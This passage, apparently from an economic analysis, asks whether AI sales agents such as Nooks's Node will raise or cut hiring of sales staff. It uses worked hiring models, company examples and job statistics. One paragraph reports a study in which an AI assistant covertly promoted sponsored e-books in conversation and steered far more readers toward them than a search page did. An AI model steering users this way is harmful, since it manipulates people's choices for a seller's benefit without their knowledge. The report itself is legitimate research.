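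Programmers adopted AI agents before salespeople did, and their experience suggests that activity can be a misleading measure of results. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before.

Sales has a similar bottleneck. Node can draft emails for as many deals as the AE likes, but the dental chain's finance director still reviews new spending once a quarter. Nooks mostly publishes figures on activity, such as meetings, and activity can grow much faster than signed contracts.

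In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a selection in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when an AI assistant promoted those books in conversation. To test how much readers valued their choice, the researchers then offered each of them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning about the promotion, about 5% of the readers whom the AI had steered gave up their book for the dollar.

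A software seller would benefit from taking customers from a rival in this way, but the gain may not last. If three scheduling companies were competing for 99 dental chains that will buy this year, each would normally win 33. One company might win 45 if it alone had a good sales agent, but if all three had one, each would be back to 33 and the clinics' managers would get a lot more email. A trial inside any one company would still show that its agent works, because salespeople without the agent would lose to rivals who have one.

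The gap is smaller in consumer retail, where a chat on a shop's website can lead to a purchase within minutes and researchers can count the money. An equivalent test of Node would give it to randomly chosen AEs and compare the value of the contracts they sign with that of colleagues without it. If AEs normally close 25% of deals and Node raised that to 30%, the trial would need about 1,250 deals in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 20 deals per AE, that is 125 AEs in total, or a few hundred to allow for differences in skill. Nooks could find that many among its 2,000 customers, but it would have to wait for the deals to close, then another year to see which buyers renew.

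## Will AI mean more salespeople or fewer?

If an agent such as Node lets a salesperson close more deals, the employer can use the gain to grow or to save on salaries. Dan Lee expects growth. When Nooks announced its financing, he wrote, "AI will make companies want more salespeople, not fewer." He had been less definite on The GTMnow Podcast in February, when he said that some companies would do the same work with fewer people, some would do more with the same people, and some would hire because each salesperson now brought in more.

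Lee also argued there that a company selling only through software will lose to a rival that sends people. He raised the objection that automated emails and calls might cancel each other out, and answered that the winner will be whoever does the most for the buyer before the sale.

Both arguments apply better to AEs than to SDRs. Lee said in the same interview that the SDR job exists because companies don't want their best sellers to spend all day finding phone numbers and writing emails. AI can now do much of that work.

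### When better salespeople lead to more hiring

Suppose an AE at the scheduling company costs $200,000 a year and signs 30 dental chains, each worth $10,000 in gross profit (what the customer pays minus the cost of serving it). The AE brings in $300,000, which is $100,000 more than the AE costs. If the AE signs 60 chains with AI, the gross profit rises to $600,000 and the company gains $400,000, before subtracting the price of the AI.

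As long as plenty of buyers remain, the company should hire as fast as it can. It can also tolerate more bad hires. If each AE either performs as above or sells nothing, two in three must succeed for hiring to break even without AI, compared with one in three with AI. AI may also shorten training. *My industry wants you to gut your sales team and replace it with AI* (Bennaceur, 2026) cites a study in which customer-support staff with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience but without one.

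But AI also halves the number of AEs needed to serve a given market. If 300 chains will buy each year, the company needs ten AEs without AI and five with it. The team ends up larger only if AI makes other buyers worth pursuing. Suppose small clinics are worth $5,000 each. Without AI, an AE would sign 30 of them and bring in $150,000, less than the AE costs. With AI, the AE would sign 60 and bring in $300,000.

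| Buyers each year | Best team without AI | Best team with AI | Profit after AEs' pay, without AI | Profit after AEs' pay, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chains | 10 | 5 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 300 chains and 300 small clinics | 10 | 10 | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| 300 chains and 1,200 small clinics | 10 | 25 | $1 million | $4 million |

All the growth in the last row comes from small clinics, the buyers a company would be most tempted to leave to software. The 20 AEs who serve them earn the company $2 million after their own pay. An AI agent working alone could bring in $3 million even if it won only half of those clinics. Lee's forecast therefore depends on mid-sized buyers that were previously too small to justify a salesperson but are large enough to insist on one.

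The size of the productivity gain matters too. If one salesperson could do the work of ten, as Lee predicted in 2024, a company would need ten times as many buyers of the same kind to keep its whole team busy.

### When every rival has the same tool

Now suppose three companies, each with ten AEs, sell to the same 900 chains, and all three have the AI. Each AE could sign 60 chains, but there are only 30 per AE, so they spend the extra time competing for the same buyers. If buyers divide in proportion to the number of AEs, each company still wins 300 chains and still makes $1 million after paying its AEs.

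A company that cut its team to five while its rivals each kept ten would win 5/25 of the buyers, or 180, and its profit would fall to $800,000. If all three cut to five, each would win 300 buyers again and make $2 million. But then any one of them could hire a sixth AE, win about 337 buyers and make nearly $2.2 million, so the teams would start to grow. In this example, no company gains by hiring or firing when all three have ten AEs.

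Competition can therefore stop companies from cutting AEs they could do without, as Lee suggests, but in this case it gives them no reason to employ more than they did before AI. It also protects AEs' jobs only if having an extra AE wins business from a rival. If buyers choose mainly on price or features, all three companies can cut AEs without losing business to the others.

SDRs face a tighter limit, because AEs have limited time for meetings. Ten AEs who can each take 20 first meetings a month need 200 in total. If each SDR books ten a month, the company needs 20 SDRs. If AI doubles the number each SDR books, ten SDRs are enough, and the company needs all 20 only if it also doubles the number of AEs.

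### Companies that have replaced salespeople

Bennaceur, whose company Attention sells AI software to sales teams, quotes a vendor's advertisement: "Replace your $90k SDR with our AI Sales Agent." Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, an October 2026 guide to such products, describes agents that find buyers, write to them, answer objections and book meetings with little supervision. It lists 11x's product first.

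The software company Vercel built its own AI sales agent. HeadTopics' *バーセル、AIエージェントで営業部署を効率化し人員を大幅削減*, a Japanese article that draws on Business Insider, reports that engineers watched Vercel's best sales development representative (SDR) for six weeks and wrote down every step. The agent now filters out spam, researches each company that makes an enquiry, drafts a reply and passes support questions to the right team. One person supervises the work that ten SDRs used to do. Vercel moved the other nine to outbound selling, where there are many more people to contact than there are incoming enquiries.

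Jason Lemkin, who founded the software industry group SaaStr, decided to stop hiring people for sales after two senior staff left suddenly, rather than pay junior salespeople about $150,000 a year. According to the Indian broadcaster HMTV's *AI replacing jobs*, the equivalent of 1.2 people now supervise about 20 AI agents that do the work of ten SDRs and AEs. This is the most direct challenge to Lee's view that AI can't close deals. But SaaStr is well known to the software companies it sells to, so its agents probably have an easier job than one selling an unfamiliar product to a dental chain.

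Two other companies support Lee, at least on AEs. EliseAI, which sells AI to housing and healthcare businesses, has increased its sales staff by 74% in a year and plans to double the team in the next 12 months. It says its AEs are three times as productive as before. If both changes happened over the same year, its sales rose about fivefold, so EliseAI hasn't run out of buyers. Bennaceur, whose customers include EliseAI, concedes that its results may owe as much to a strong product or a growing market as to AI.

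Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in May 2026 that his company was expanding mostly in sales, while its number of engineers had stayed at about 15,000 for two years. *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents can "qualify" and "provide service" but don't yet sell. Qualifying buyers is a large part of an SDR's job, so his remark is better news for AEs than for SDRs. Mint's *Salesforce hit by fresh layoffs* reports that the company eliminated 86 positions in California on 7 August, some of them in sales, but that is too few to show that the expansion has stopped.

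Between these positions, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that AI removes the "marginal hire". A team that would have added two people manages with those it has, and the company never advertises the jobs. His example is engineers, but in the plan for a 2026 survey of sales and marketing teams, he hypothesizes that AI's main effect there may be flatter SDR hiring rather than higher revenue. He also expects buyers to use AI to evaluate products and even negotiate, which would weaken the case for sending a human to build a relationship.

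### SDR hiring has fallen further than AE hiring

A survey of software companies supports the distinction between the two jobs. SaaStr's *The Great SDR Downsizing* reports that 36% of companies had cut their SDR teams over the previous 12 months, while 19% had enlarged them. For AEs, 25% had cut and 28% had added. According to KQ2, the venture firm Emergence Capital ran the survey, which covered more than 560 companies in 2025, and SDR teams shrank mostly because companies didn't replace people who left. The percentages count every company equally, however many people it hired or lost, so they don't show how the total number of jobs changed.

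American technology companies that sell to businesses posted 22,988 jobs in sales, marketing and customer service in the first quarter of 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier, according to Kyle Poyar's newsletter Growth Unhinged. Openings for SDRs fell further, by 21%, but most of that drop came with a general slowdown. AEs and solution engineers, who answer buyers' technical questions, made up three in five openings. This shows that companies still want people who close deals, although they may be advertising fewer of these jobs than a year earlier.

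AI companies are an exception. They more than doubled their SDR headcount in a year, and OpenAI and Cursor, a Nooks customer, are among those hiring. Lee's argument is strongest for these companies because they have money and many buyers they haven't reached. But they employ only 2% of the people in these jobs. If their share of SDRs is similar, the doubling added about 1% to the total number of SDRs.

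Customer support staff make up only 2.2% of sales, marketing and service employees at the same AI companies, compared with 6.6% at the other technology companies. Across the whole sample, support vacancies fell by 37%. Customers don't have many more problems just because a company solves them faster, so support resembles the market of 300 chains in the first row of the table.

Official statistics don't separate SDRs from AEs. The closest category is probably sales representatives for services other than advertising, insurance, finance and travel. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow 2.7% between 2025 and 2035, according to Wagedex's *Sales Representatives, Wholesale and Manufacturing, Technical and Scientific Products Job Outlook*. The Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects slightly faster growth of 3.5% for all jobs, and a 5.3% fall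 in the number of customer service representatives.

YCharts' *US Employed Persons* (2026) lists 30.72 million sales and office workers in December 2025, 0.1% more than a year earlier. This is the broadest count and includes cashiers and clerks, so the number of software sales jobs could have changed a lot without noticeably affecting the total.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found that the United States has fewer white-collar jobs overall than it would if they had kept growing at their 2005–2019 rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the total at about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million, a shortfall of about 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

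The researchers say that employers mostly never hired these people, rather than laying them off, as Tunguz's argument predicts. They name AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation back RAISE US, according to Semafor's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, so RAISE US has no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm AI does.

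AI is unlikely to have started the decline. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, finds that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the largest share of their vacancies between May 2022 and May 2026, but that the fall began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline. In Texas, the Dallas Fed found that companies with more exposed jobs had cut their vacancies by 5–6% by the middle of 2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026.

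By contrast, Semafor's *Debatable* cites a study by the payments company Ramp, in which companies that adopted AI increased their staff by 10.2% over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by more. But this may be because growing companies are more willing to buy AI, just as EliseAI's success might explain both its hiring and its spending on software.

In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of vacancies that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that senior vacancies across all occupations rose almost 15% in the year to May 2026, while entry-level ones fell 7.5%. Most SDRs are beginners, unlike most AEs, so the difference between them may be part of a wider shift towards experienced workers.

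Replacing sales development representatives (SDRs) with AI agents may also leave a company short of account executives (AEs) later. Many technology companies use the SDR job to train future AEs and promote the best. A company that replaces its SDRs saves their salaries now, but in a few years it may have to hire AEs trained elsewhere. If its rivals have also replaced their SDRs, those AEs will be expensive.

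### Is Nooks's own hiring good evidence?

Lee's evidence is that Node made the Nooks sales team so productive that the company is "accelerating hiring". That may be true, but a company growing this fast would need more salespeople even if AI greatly reduced the number needed per dollar of sales. If Nooks had to sell 2.9 times as much and each account executive sold twice as much, it would need 45% more account executives. Without the AI, it would need 190% more.

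The financing gives Nooks another reason to hire. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that an AE costs $200,000 and the fund pays 80% of that for a 20% return. Nooks puts in $40,000 upfront and later repays the fund's $160,000 plus $32,000. If the AE brought in $300,000 without AI, Nooks would be $68,000 better off. Nooks could therefore afford to hire faster even if Node didn't make its AEs more productive, provided the agreement covers salaries.

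Nooks's 100-odd vacancies equal about half of its February staff, but they are spread across the company, and Lee doesn't say how many are for SDRs or AEs. The numbers of SDRs and AEs Nooks employed before and after Node, along with the sales they produced, would be much better evidence. If Nooks now employs fewer SDRs per AE, its own experience would support half of the opposing case.

Nooks also has a commercial interest in the forecast. It has charged per user for its dialer and coaching, so it earns less from a customer that shrinks its sales team. Nooks is less committed to hiring in its marketing than Lee is. On his author page, it promises customers "more pipeline without adding headcount", which would mainly attract companies that plan to keep their sales teams the same size.
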